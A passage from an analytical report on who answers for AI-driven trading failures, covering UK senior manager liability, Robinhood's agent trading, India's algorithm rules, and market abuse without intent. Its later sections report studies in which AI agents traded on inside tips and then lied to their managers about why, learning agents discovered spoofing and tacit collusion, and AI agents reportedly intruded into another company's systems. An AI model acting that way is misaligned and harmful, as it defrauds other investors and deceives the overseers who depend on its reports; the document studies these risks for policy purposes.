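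This doesn't look much like a moral crumple zone. Abarca designed and managed the programme, had been instrumental in postponing it in 2017, and could have challenged the letter. The PRA did not find him dishonest or reckless. It faulted him for his own assurance to the board, as Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* pointed out, so the case left open whether a senior manager might also be liable for subordinates' failings.

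An officer who approves a rented model because the supplier has vouched for it would be in a position similar to Abarca's, although that case involved neither AI nor trading. Even without understanding the model's code, the officer could avoid Abarca's mistake by reading the supplier's assurance closely and asking which tests the supplier had finished.

The PRA set Abarca's fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then cut it by 30% because he settled early. He paid £81,620, about a tenth of a year's income, five years after the failure. In the example above, even a certain fine of that size would be too small to make testing worthwhile for the officer. Under the reasonable-steps standard, running the tests would save the officer about £1,600 a year in expected fines but cost £2,000 in lost bonus. A published finding of misconduct may well hurt a career more than the fine does,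 but that harm is harder to measure.

### How often regulators punish senior managers

Data the FCA released in 2024 show that it had closed 32 investigations into senior managers since January 2022. Two ended in a fine or public censure, none in a ban, and 28 without formal action. In the other two, the FCA stopped pursuing possible breaches of the senior managers regime during the investigation. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* counted 68 investigations since 2017 and only two final notices, which the FCA publishes when it decides to punish someone.

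If every serious failure led to an investigation and two in 30 investigations ended in punishment, q would be about 7%. The officer in the example would then run the tests only if the punishment cost at least £3 million, or £1.5 million under the reasonable-steps standard. The real q is probably lower, because many failures never lead to an investigation of an individual. Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA* investigation put the share of senior manager posts under open investigation at about one in 5,000.

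A low rate of punishment isn't necessarily a fault, since some of those 28 managers may have done nothing wrong. An investigation that lasts for years is unpleasant enough to deter careless managers from cutting corners, whatever its result. But it also deters careful managers from taking the job, so it is a poor substitute for a prompt decision.

The FCA has become more active and, in some cases, faster. Ashurst found that seven of the 45 individuals the FCA began to investigate between November 2024 and July 2025 were senior managers. Between July 2024 and March 2026, ten enforcement operations reached a public outcome within 16 months, according to the FCA's *Enforcement data*.

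The recent cases don't all concern poor oversight. In October 2026 the FCA banned the former chief executive of Vector Wealth and fined him almost £270,000 (*FCA bans and fines ex-CEO after misconduct led to £4m losses*, Professional Adviser, 2026). He had dishonestly acted as a front for a disqualified director, so the case is a poor guide to what an honest officer who supervises a model badly can expect.

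In June 2026 the FCA also proposed raising the minimum starting figure for penalties for serious market abuse by individuals from £100,000 to £150,000, according to Lewis Silkin's *The FCA sharpens its penalty rulebook* (2026). The figure had not changed since 2010, so part of the increase only makes up for inflation. The FCA also proposed clarifying when it can increase a fine because the person is wealthy. These changes would raise F but not q. The two are interchangeable in the model, but research on ordinary crime generally finds that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the punishment.

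### What managers report, and what they do

Most of the evidence that the UK regime works comes from asking the people it covers. In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour. The PRA advised caution because it was surveying firms it regulates. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* adds that the sample was less than a tenth of the firms the PRA regulates.

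UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and concluded that banks had become more cautious about taking risks, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. Caution can be good or bad for customers, since a manager who orders the wasteful second round of tests is also being cautious.

Junior staff have less reason to praise the regime. The Banking Standards Board, an independent body funded by its member banks, asked employees whether senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The increase is encouraging, but the survey had no comparison group and covered a wider range of staff over time.

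Interviews give a better idea of how managers respond. Industry insiders interviewed for Hickman and Brener's *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024) said that firms now document decisions more clearly. Some also described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risk to protect themselves. The interviewees did not support reports that candidates demand "danger money", and they generally thought the regime had done little to hinder recruitment. But *Held to account*, by the hedge fund industry's trade body, AIMA, found evidence that some future leaders would decline senior posts.

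Australia's regime for bank executives offers another test. Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, surveyed executives and the people who report to them at 15 organisations, and interviewed 41 of them. Executives felt more accountable and worked more diligently because of the regime. The most common complaint was the paperwork needed to document reasonable steps, according to Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*, and there was little sign of excessive fear or trouble with recruitment. The benefits varied from bank to bank. Including the executives' staff makes this stronger evidence than a survey of executives alone, but the study still relies on what people say about behaviour.

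Records of what firms did are less favourable to the senior managers regime. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported cutting the variable pay of someone responsible after nearly 400 risk events, but the PRA couldn't confirm that the regime had added to these cuts. In about four and a half years, across about 7,850 senior manager posts, the PRA received only 16 notifications that firms had disciplined senior managers for breaking its conduct rules. Managers may have behaved well, or firms may have been reluctant to discipline them or to report doing so.

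The regime may reduce risk partly by screening who gets senior posts. In the year to September 2020, firms made 1,360 applications for senior manager posts and withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected one, but some firms probably withdrew candidates when they expected a refusal. A bill introduced in May 2026 would let the regulators accept a notification for some posts instead of approving each appointment. Lawyers warned that this could let in unsuitable people, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

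None of these studies measures whether the regime reduced the number or size of failures at the firms it covers. The regime has applied to banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other firms since 2019, so researchers could compare complaints or trading errors before and after each date, although the pandemic would complicate the last comparison.

Nineteenth-century evidence does link personal liability to measured risk. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks whose managers married after the change, and so had less family wealth at stake, borrowed more and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This suggests that liability can change behaviour when it puts a large part of a manager's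 wealth at risk. A fine of a tenth of a year's income is a much weaker incentive.

### Other ways to make care pay

Personal liability has to be weighed against measures that act on the firm, the officer's pay or the software's developer. The table applies four of these measures to the same example.

| Measure | What changes | Effect on the decision to test | What could prevent it from working |
|---|---|---|---|
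| Strict liability for the firm | The firm bears the whole £100 million loss | The tests save the firm £1 million for £0.6 million | The firm has only £40 million, so they save it just £0.4 million |
| Deferred pay | The officer loses £400,000 of unpaid bonus after any failure | The tests save the officer £4,000 for £2,000 | The board decides not to cancel the bonus |
| Insurance for the whole loss | The premium is £1 million lower for firms that test | The firm tests to get the lower premium | The insurer can't check and charges everyone the same |
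| Developer liability | The developer pays for losses its software causes | The developer tests once for all its customers | A contract limits what the developer owes |

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. This suits opaque models, because a court doesn't have to decide whether the firm tested them adequately. A firm that had to pay the whole loss would also have a good reason to discipline its own officers, so public penalties on them would add less. However, it would be very difficult to identify everyone who lost money in a market-wide fall and work out how much each was owed. Some firms might also withdraw useful services rather than pay for failures they couldn't have prevented.

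A firm can defer part of a bonus for several years and cancel it if a problem emerges, or claw back money it has already paid. It can do this without waiting for a regulator to prove misconduct, so punishment may be much more likely. But a board that encouraged the risk may not want to punish the officer who took it. A cap on bonuses, which the UK abolished in October 2023, can also weaken deferral because a smaller bonus leaves less to take back. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) argues that no empirical evidence had shown pay restrictions to be necessary or sufficient to limit banks' risks.

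Insurance can worsen moral hazard because it moves the loss to someone else. It reduces risk only if the insurer checks what the firm does and sets the premium accordingly. For a trading firm, the insurer might ask for test results, the history of its limits and proof that the kill switch works. UK rules forbid a firm from paying an employee's regulatory fine or insuring against it, although a policy may cover the legal costs of a defence. Without that ban, a firm could largely cancel the effect of the officer's penalty.

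Developer liability makes most sense when many firms rent the same model. Suppose a £2 million test would reduce the expected loss at each of 20 firms by £0.5 million. No single firm would pay for the test, even though it would save the firms £10 million in total. The developer could pay for it once and spread the cost. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help an investor who only lost money on a bad trade.

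These measures can work together. *When the music stops*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, recommends an "accountability stack" that combines several tools, since each leaves gaps. It adds that they all depend on good supervision and enforcement. For a trading firm, a sensible combination would make the firm pay for as much of the loss as possible and put some of the officer's deferred pay at risk. Regulators could then reserve personal penalties for officers who had the power to prevent a failure but did not.

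In the United States, Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy proposed a different approach in the FAIRR Act of December 2023. The bill would have made anyone who directly or indirectly deployed an AI model responsible for the model's breaches of securities law, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. This would have applied the UK's standard for senior managers to any person or firm that deployed a model. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. Its wording would have been fairly easy to apply to a bank that runs its own trading model, but much harder where one company builds an agent, a customer instructs it and a broker carries out its orders.

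## Who is responsible when a customer connects an outside AI agent?

Since 27 May 2026, Robinhood, a US broker with about 29 million customers, has let customers trade through AI agents built by other companies. The customer gives the instructions, another company's model interprets them, and Robinhood carries out the orders. If a trade goes wrong, the customer, the AI company and Robinhood can each blame one of the others.

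### How Agentic Trading works

The customer opens and funds a separate account, then connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, the agent can then look up prices, simulate an order to get warnings, and place or cancel a real one. Simulating an order and placing one are done with separate tools, so an agent can apparently place an order without getting the warnings.

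At launch, Robinhood (2026) promised a notification for every trade, a live activity feed and a button that disconnects the agent. The agent can spend only the money in its own account, but Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says it can read data from all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, positions and order history. Those details then go to the AI company. According to Almazora, FINRA has seen a notable increase in criminals taking over accounts with stolen credentials, so having another copy of the details elsewhere is a real risk.

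The agent can trade without the customer approving each order, as InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* noted. Robinhood launched a credit card for agents on the same day and let customers choose to approve every purchase on it, but for trades it promised only that agents would preview orders "when appropriate".

On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced a second version, Robinhood Agents, which runs inside the Robinhood app on models from OpenAI and other developers. In this version, the customer approves each trade unless they turn that setting off. The company also plans "Loops", standing instructions that an agent repeats around the clock.

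### How many people use it

Robinhood counted more than 70,000 agentic accounts in early July, according to The Information, and more than 150,000 customers with such accounts by late September. These figures differ mainly because they are from different dates. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's own statement is that agents use its *tools* that often, and looking up a share price counts as using a tool. That is about 200 uses per customer per day, and most are presumably lookups, since some customers use their agents mainly for research.

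Robinhood customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts by late October, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the company's earnings call. That is less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, and roughly $1,700 per customer with an agentic account. Most of these customers seem to be experimenting, and some are running different agents against each other to see which does best.

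At first, agents could only buy and sell shares. They can now also trade options and cryptocurrency, though not yet futures or event contracts, according to Finder. Options can lose their whole value within days, so an agent trading them can empty a small account much faster than it could with shares alone. Other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, also let customers connect agents.

### What each party controls

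| Party | What it controls | What it can't see or do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The choice of agent, the instructions, the money in the account and the disconnect button | Inspect the model, or undo a completed trade |
| Broker | The account, the tools and types of order open to agents, and limits on orders | Choose or test an outside agent, or necessarily see the customer's conversation with it |
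| AI developer | The model, its updates and its built-in safeguards | Change the broker's limits, or know what the customer hasn't mentioned |
| Regulator | Rules, examinations and penalties for brokers and advisers | Routinely supervise a developer that isn't registered with it |

Robinhood's terms put nearly all the responsibility on the customer. Robinhood states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents" and that customers "assume all risk" for the orders. Customers must also make sure that the agent is working as intended, even though Robinhood warns in the same text that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

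SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents* (2026) reported that Robinhood's support staff can help with disputes by comparing what the customer asked for with what the agent did. But a customer using an outside agent gives instructions on the AI company's system, so Robinhood may see only the resulting orders. It is hard to tell from Robinhood's statement how staff would obtain the customer's instructions.

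A disclaimer can't remove a broker's legal duties. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any term that waives compliance with the Act or with FINRA's rules. So Robinhood must still keep records, protect customers' data and seek the best reasonably available terms for each order. The disclaimers matter most where the law is unclear, above all on whether a broker must check what an outside agent is doing.

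FINRA hasn't filled that gap. Ruppert wrote that its rules continue to apply when member firms use AI, but here the customer is using it. FINRA's December suggestion that agents should have no access to trading systems seems to concern agents that firms use themselves. If it also covered customers' agents, it would advise against Robinhood's whole product.

### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins about AI agents in retail accounts. The published letter (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) has seven names, but Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) and other reports list eight. The press release, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026), includes the eighth, Brittany Pettersen.

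The members asked for answers by 31 July. The table follows the six groups in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a blog post about the letter.

| Theme | Questions | What the members asked |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 1, 2 | Did the SEC consult brokers and AI firms, or give anyone approval or guidance? |
| Safeguards | 3, 5 | Does it require or recommend limits on funds, positions and orders, or approvals, logs and dispute processes? |
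| Responsibility | 4, 6, 7, 8 | What do developers owe? Does using an outside agent reduce the broker's duties? When must an agent or its developer register, and must it act in the customer's best interest? |
| Reliability and data | 9, 10, 12 | Can these models comply with securities law? Who may use customers' data? What if an agent acts on false or planted information? |
| Herding | 11 | Could similar agents all trade the same way at once? |
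| Powers | 13 | Does the SEC have enough authority, or must Congress act? |

The members also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics. The proposal would have applied fairly well to Robinhood's in-app agents, but an outside agent may favour certain investments because of its training data, without any benefit to the broker.

elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August. That is fairly normal, since a letter from the minority party isn't a subpoena and agencies often answer late or in private. The SEC's regulatory agenda, published in July, also included no rule on agentic trading. At the end of September, Roberts still found it unclear who would be liable if an agent's trades went wrong.

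Question 6, on the broker's duties, is the hardest. Atkins's principle that firms answer for the tools they deploy is easy to apply when a broker builds its own agent. But if a developer builds the agent, a customer connects it and a broker gives it access, any of the three could be said to have deployed it. Robinhood's position is weaker for its in-app agents, because the company selects the models, connects them and charges for their use. Yet Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, which advertises the in-app agents, carries the same statement that the company doesn't control or supervise agents. The statement may be meant only for the outside agents advertised on the same page, but a customer could easily miss the distinction.

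Question 7 is about when a developer must register. US law generally requires a business that gives advice about securities for pay to register as an investment adviser. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that publishers of genuine, impersonal newsletters don't have to register. An agent that has read a customer's holdings and proposes trades to suit them is much less like a newsletter. But the customer pays for a general-purpose model that also writes emails and code, so a developer could argue that nobody paid it for investment advice.

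### The broker's case and the critics' case

Customers of self-directed brokers have always been free to buy shares on bad advice, whether from a newsletter, a relative or a spreadsheet, and nobody expects the broker to audit the source. Robinhood regards AI agents in much the same way. According to Roberts, it believes that hosting them isn't financial advice and that following one is like asking the internet or a friend.

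The separate account makes this argument much stronger. A customer who deposits $1,700 and lets an agent buy shares with it can lose that money, but the agent can't reach the rest of their savings. Without such an account, customers who want an agent may connect one unofficially, perhaps by giving it the password to the account that holds all their savings. A broker that had to vet every outside model would probably approve two or three from large companies and ban the rest. That would protect some customers, but it would also stop people from using agents they had built and tested themselves.

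Critics reply that, unlike an outside agent, a friend who suggests a trade doesn't usually place the order, and the broker doesn't usually earn money each time the friend has an idea. Robinhood charges no commission on shares, but trading firms pay it for sending them its customers' orders, so it tends to earn more when customers trade more, whether or not the trades are good. The customer or the AI company, rather than Robinhood, pays to run an outside agent's model.

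Frequent trading could do a lot of harm without anything looking wrong. An agent that buys and sells a $1,700 portfolio once every trading day makes about 500 trades a year. If each trade costs the customer 0.02% of the portfolio, or at most 34 cents, through the gap between buying and selling prices, the yearly total is about 10%, or $170. A human broker who recommended that much trading would have to justify it under Regulation Best Interest, but nobody at the brokerage firm recommended these trades.

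The incentive may be weaker than critics fear. The Information notes that trading firms might pay less for agents' orders if agents react quickly to news, because those orders would be harder to profit from. The firms might pay more if the agents turn out to be predictable. Either way, the critics are right that a regulated company earns money from trades that no regulated person supervises. The separate account limits how much a customer can lose, but it doesn't give the broker a reason to prevent those losses.

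### How India made the broker answerable

India's markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), took a different approach in a circular of 4 February 2025. Unregulated platforms had been advertising high returns from automated strategies, and SEBI wanted someone it already regulated to be responsible for them. A company that supplies an algorithm through a broker's software connection is now legally the broker's agent. The broker must handle customers' complaints about the algorithm and monitor the connection for prohibited activity.

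The stock exchange must approve the algorithm before the supplier can offer it. The exchange also assigns the algorithm an identifier that goes on every order it sends, so the exchange can find and stop those orders without blocking orders from the broker's other customers. If customers can't see the algorithm's logic, the supplier must register with SEBI as a research analyst and keep a research report on the algorithm. Changing the logic means registering the algorithm again.

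SEBI has lighter rules for investors who write their own algorithms. They need to register an algorithm only if it exceeds ten orders a second, the threshold set by the exchanges. Slower algorithms carry a general tag.

This division would be difficult to apply to a customer who connects a chatbot. The customer can't see the model's logic, which suggests that the developer should register it. But the customer may have written the whole strategy as instructions in plain English, and could reasonably claim to have built the algorithm. On that reading, an agent that sends one order a minute would be far below the threshold, and the exchange would have nothing to approve. If the developer had to register the agent instead, one that devises a new strategy every morning might need a new registration each time. Buckley and colleagues objected to licensing AI models in general for much the same reason.

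SEBI planned to apply the rules from 1 August 2025, postponed the start to 1 October, and then set brokers a series of deadlines ending on 1 April 2026. From January, brokers that had missed the earlier deadlines could not take on new retail customers for this kind of trading. Registering algorithms and rebuilding connections evidently took more work than SEBI had expected. The full rules have applied for only eight months, too short a time to judge whether they reduce investors' losses.

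India should at least find the question easier to study, because its exchanges can identify retail algorithmic orders by their tags. The US audit trail identifies the broker and the customer's account, so the SEC would need to ask each broker which accounts had agents, and might then have to ask customers which agents they used. Tagging is probably the easiest part of India's framework for other countries to copy, because it doesn't require anyone to approve a model.

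### One misread instruction

A customer puts $5,000 in a Robinhood agentic account and tells an outside agent to buy $500 of one company's shares every week for ten weeks. The agent misreads this and places all ten orders within a minute. Robinhood sends ten notifications, but the customer is in a meeting. The next morning the company reports poor results and its shares fall 30%. The customer loses $1,500, instead of the $150 they would have lost if the agent had placed only the first week's order.

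If existing duties are enough, the customer probably bears the extra $1,350. The customer chose the share, so the broker recommended nothing, and it carried out valid orders at fair prices. The customer could pursue the developer, but the developer's terms may well limit what it owes. A claim against the broker would normally go to private arbitration, which doesn't set binding precedents. This outcome fits the terms the customer accepted, but it gives the broker little reason to prevent similar cases.

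A named officer at the broker could answer for the connection, including the tools it offers, its default settings and its alerts, but not for a model the broker never chose. If an update made one popular model misread weekly instructions, the officer might see 300 accounts spend all their cash on one company's shares on the same day. The officer could then block that model's connection and call the developer. This would be too late for the first customer but might protect most of those whose agents had not yet traded.

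Requiring approval would very likely have prevented the loss, because a second request to buy the same share a few seconds after the first would look odd to almost anyone. Customers are also the best reviewers, because only they know what the instruction meant. The requirement is much safer as a setting in the broker's own system than as an instruction to the agent. Robinhood tells customers that an outside agent can trade without confirmation if they have asked it to. This implies that the agent decides when to ask, and an agent that can misread "every week" could also misread an instruction to ask first. But customers who want an agent to trade while they sleep will turn the broker's setting off.

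A software limit works at any hour if it is the right kind. A cap of $500 on each order would have let all ten through. A hard block on putting more than 25% of the account into one share in a day would have stopped the third order, leaving the customer with $1,000 of shares and a loss of $300. For customers who want to put everything into one share, the broker could let them confirm that in its app, which would take a few seconds.

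The last remedy seems the best starting point, because the broker can write the limit once and apply it to every agent, including ones it knows nothing about. The economic argument for liability also favours this remedy, since liability does the most good when it falls on whoever can prevent the loss at the lowest cost. Under this approach, the broker would be liable when it fails to apply a limit it has promised, the developer for faults it knew about and didn't fix, and the customer for instructions that the agent carried out correctly.

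Capping the account protects the customer's other savings but not other investors. If thousands of agents on the same model bought the same share within a minute, people who had never connected an agent could pay an inflated price.

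## What happens when a system breaks market rules and nobody intended it?

When thousands of agents buy the same share at once, the investors who overpay may have nobody to blame, because each customer only wanted to buy a share, which is legal. Cases are harder when software does something that would be an offence if a person did it on purpose.

Suppose the fund from the earlier example replaces its execution algorithm with one that learns by trial and error, and rewards it for buying cheaply. After some weeks, the software learns to place 30 large sell orders and cancel them all before it buys, as in the earlier surveillance example. This is spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, usually to mislead other traders. If this saves five cents a share on 200,000 shares, the fund gains $10,000 at the expense of the people who sold to it, though nobody at the fund asked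 for the spoofing or knows about it.

### Why intent matters

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, prohibits any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud". As Manabat (2026) explains in *Artificial Insider*, the SEC and the courts built the ban on insider trading on this rule, although the term does not appear in it. The Supreme Court has held that a breach requires scienter, a guilty state of mind, and most courts accept recklessness as enough. In futures markets, the law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel the order.

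Prosecutors have found that intent in a trader's instructions to a programmer. A Chicago jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015 after hearing his programmer testify that Coscia had asked for software that worked like a decoy. The fund's developers gave no such instruction. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that scienter is harder to analyse where no individual formed the intent. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, doubt officials' assurances that existing law is adequate, especially in criminal cases.

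EU and UK law depends more on effects. Under Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, an order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. A trader has a defence if they can show both that they had a legitimate reason and that they followed an accepted market practice. The fund's 30 sell orders very probably break this rule whatever anyone intended. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal held, in a case against Winterflood Securities under an earlier UK law, that market abuse did not require an intention to manipulate. Intent still matters to criminal charges and to the size of a penalty.

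There is good reason to consider intent, though. Market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell, legitimately cancel most of their orders as prices change. A rule based only on cancelled orders and falling prices could punish them for doing their job.

Someone may also form a guilty state of mind while the software is running. Suppose an analyst opens a surveillance alert on Tuesday about Monday's sell orders and tells the head of the desk, who leaves the algorithm on because it is saving money. From then on, a US prosecutor can point to someone who knew about the orders. This gives a cynical firm a reason not to check its algorithms, although a court may treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness.

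### Software that learns to manipulate

The fund's algorithm is hypothetical, but researchers have produced the same behaviour in simulated markets. Byrd (2023), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, used reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns which earn the most reward. Byrd rewarded a trading agent only for profit, and it discovered by itself that spoofing was the best strategy. Byrd had trained a second program to recognise spoofing, and then made that program's output part of the agent's reward. The agent stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than a spoofer would have.

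*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a trick that works because one large order usually moves the price less than several small orders that add up to the same size. If each order moves the price by one cent times the square root of the number of shares, an order for 100 shares moves it by ten cents. A trader who makes ten purchases of 100 shares, starting at $40, pays $40.45 a share on average and raises the price to $41. The trader then sells all 1,000 shares at once for about $41 each, and the price falls by only 32 cents. The trader makes $550 before trading costs without needing to know anything about the company.

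In one experiment, a learning agent found profitable ways to manipulate prices in a simulated market without being told how the market worked. It succeeded when prices were moderately volatile, but when they were very volatile, neither the agent nor a conventional method could find a profitable strategy. The agent had to finish with no shares, so manipulating the price was its only way to make money, whereas a real execution algorithm has legitimate ways to earn its reward. The experiment shows that software can discover manipulation from limited data, but gives little evidence of how often it would.

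### Collusion without communication

Algorithms can also harm other investors by competing less with each other. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates two learning programs that receive a share's true value and repeatedly choose how much to trade, but can't communicate. Other investors trade at random or buy when the price looks low, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders.

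The programs would gain by buying fewer shares, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the share is worth $12 more than the market expects, and each share the programs buy raises the price by one cent.

| What the two programs do | Price rise | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Compete: each buys 400 | $8.00 | $1,600 |
| Hold back: each buys 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 |
| One holds back at 300, the other buys 450 | $7.50 | $1,350 and $2,025 |

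Both do better if they hold back, but each is tempted to buy more. A human cartel would normally deal with this through an agreement and threats.

The programs use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each keeps an estimate of how valuable every possible order is in every situation, and updates it after each trade:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

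The researchers set α, the weight on new experience, at 0.01 and ρ, the weight on future profits, at 0.95. At first the programs often choose orders at random, but they increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate.

When random trading is light and many investors ignore news about the share's value, the last price shows fairly well whether the other program held back. The programs learn to trade cautiously after a normal price and aggressively after an unusual one. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and it works like a threat. When Dou and colleagues disturbed the price to test this, small disturbances had no effect on average, but larger ones led both programs to trade aggressively in the next period and, more weakly, in the one after. On a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel), the programs averaged about 0.75, and their profits were about 10% above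 the competitive level. When the researchers stopped the programs from using the last price, the score fell to zero.

When random trading is heavy, collusion arises from bad learning. Suppose the estimate for a large order is 100, the estimate for a cautious one is 90, and the best estimate for the next situation is also 90. If the large order happens to lose 2,000, its estimate falls to about 80. The program then switches to the cautious order and may never get the results that would correct the estimate. A lucky gain of 2,000 would raise the estimate to about 120, but the program would keep using the large order until ordinary results corrected the mistake. Programs therefore tend to abandon large orders permanently after an unlucky loss, even if lucky gains favor those orders for a while. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

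In both cases the market became less liquid and its prices less accurate. According to Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, when random trading was light, the losers were mainly investors who ignore news, and when it was heavy, they were mainly those who trade at random.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. This is largely right as a description of current law. Dou and colleagues note that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, and that a stricter definition might exclude collusion through bad learning. The European effects test may not cover this conduct either, because buying 300 shares instead of 400 doesn't obviously send a false signal. But the objection doesn't address the economic harm, since investors lose the same amount with or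 without an agreement.

The stronger reason for doubt is that the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to learn, in a market whose basic features never changed. At one decision a second during US trading hours, that would take from about three years to more than 8,000. A firm could train its software much faster in a simulator, but the software would then have learned to cooperate with simulated rivals, and real rivals might behave differently. Real markets also have more than two informed traders, and Dou and colleagues found that collusion weakens as their number grows. Collusion would be a greater concern if a few firms dominated trading in some market and bought their models from the same supplier.

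Language models may reach similar outcomes sooner because they already know something about markets. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), AI sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, but pressure to act urgently could sustain it. The sellers often earned less when they colluded more, so some of the apparent collusion may have been poor trading. A high price alone is therefore weak evidence of collusion, especially since *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of AI traders settle at the competitive price less reliably than markets of human traders, even in the basic auction.

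### AI agents with an inside tip

In 2023, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known experiment on insider trading by AI. It had GPT-4 play a trading agent at a struggling company and gave it a tip about a secret merger. Fortune (2023) described one run in which the model first declined to trade because of the risk. After a user warned that the company might fail and added "We're all counting on you", the model bought the shares and hid the tip from its manager.

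The experiment was an important demonstration, but *DecepEval* (2026) notes that it used a single task and scenario. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the researchers supplied the role and the objective, so the model may have been continuing a story instead of forming its own plan to deceive. This matters to whether a model can have intent, but the people who sold the shares would be harmed either way.

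Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran a much larger version of the experiment with seven models. They varied the instructions and the pressure, and compared single agents with teams of three. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs and teams in 68.2%. In about 91% of those cases, the agent or team then misreported why it had traded, and nearly all repeated the false explanation when the manager asked directly. Telling agents to act ethically was not enough to prevent misconduct when the company's survival was at stake.

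The difference between teams and single agents may partly reflect how the researchers divided the work. One team member was assigned to pass on both public and private information, which could have made the tip look like a legitimate input. A bank that assigns one agent to collect everything relevant would make the same mistake.

These results don't show how often current trading systems misbehave. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and another AI model judged whether the reports were deceptive. More capable models may well behave better. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace for goods, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 never sold without a required approval, while MiniMax M2.5 broke the rules about 23 times on average. Training can also help. When Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, the share of team runs with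 an improper trade fell from 68% to 37%.

The wording of the instructions matters too. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that most models always complied with a strictly worded rule when they had no other incentives, but complied substantially less when the researchers also stated the penalty. Perhaps stating the penalty leads models to weigh it against the benefits of breaking the rule. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), an experiment on misusing customers' money, tentatively suggested something similar, that most models may treat breaking the law as just another drawback to weigh. A firm should therefore probably tell its agent that it must not trade on inside information, and leave out the size of the fine.

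If an agent traded on a tip with real money, both US and EU law would be hard to apply. A US prosecutor would look for a person who knew about the tip or was reckless. In the EU, an outsider who receives a tip breaks the rule only if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was inside information. The EU also protects firms that keep inside information away from the "natural person" who decides to trade, but when an agent makes that decision, there may be no such person.

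### What could replace intent

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human instruction. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 16 July but did not know whose models were responsible until OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own, according to Cameron's *The five-day gap*. In September the lawyer Joseph Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* how regulators could respond to a similar incident in securities, and whether anything could substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. In an earlier article in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* series, Hall had urged Congress to act promptly instead of leaving regulators to work out the rules through trial-and-error enforcement.

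One option is to punish the firm for failing to supervise. But the US statute that covers brokers penalises a failure to supervise "another person" who commits a violation, and there may be no such person if the software alone caused the breach. A broker can breach FINRA's Rule 3110 by having a poor supervisory system, even if no person committed a violation, but the rule doesn't apply to hedge funds. Manabat wants brokers and advisers to adopt insider trading policies written specifically for AI, which would at least make it clearer what they had failed to do.

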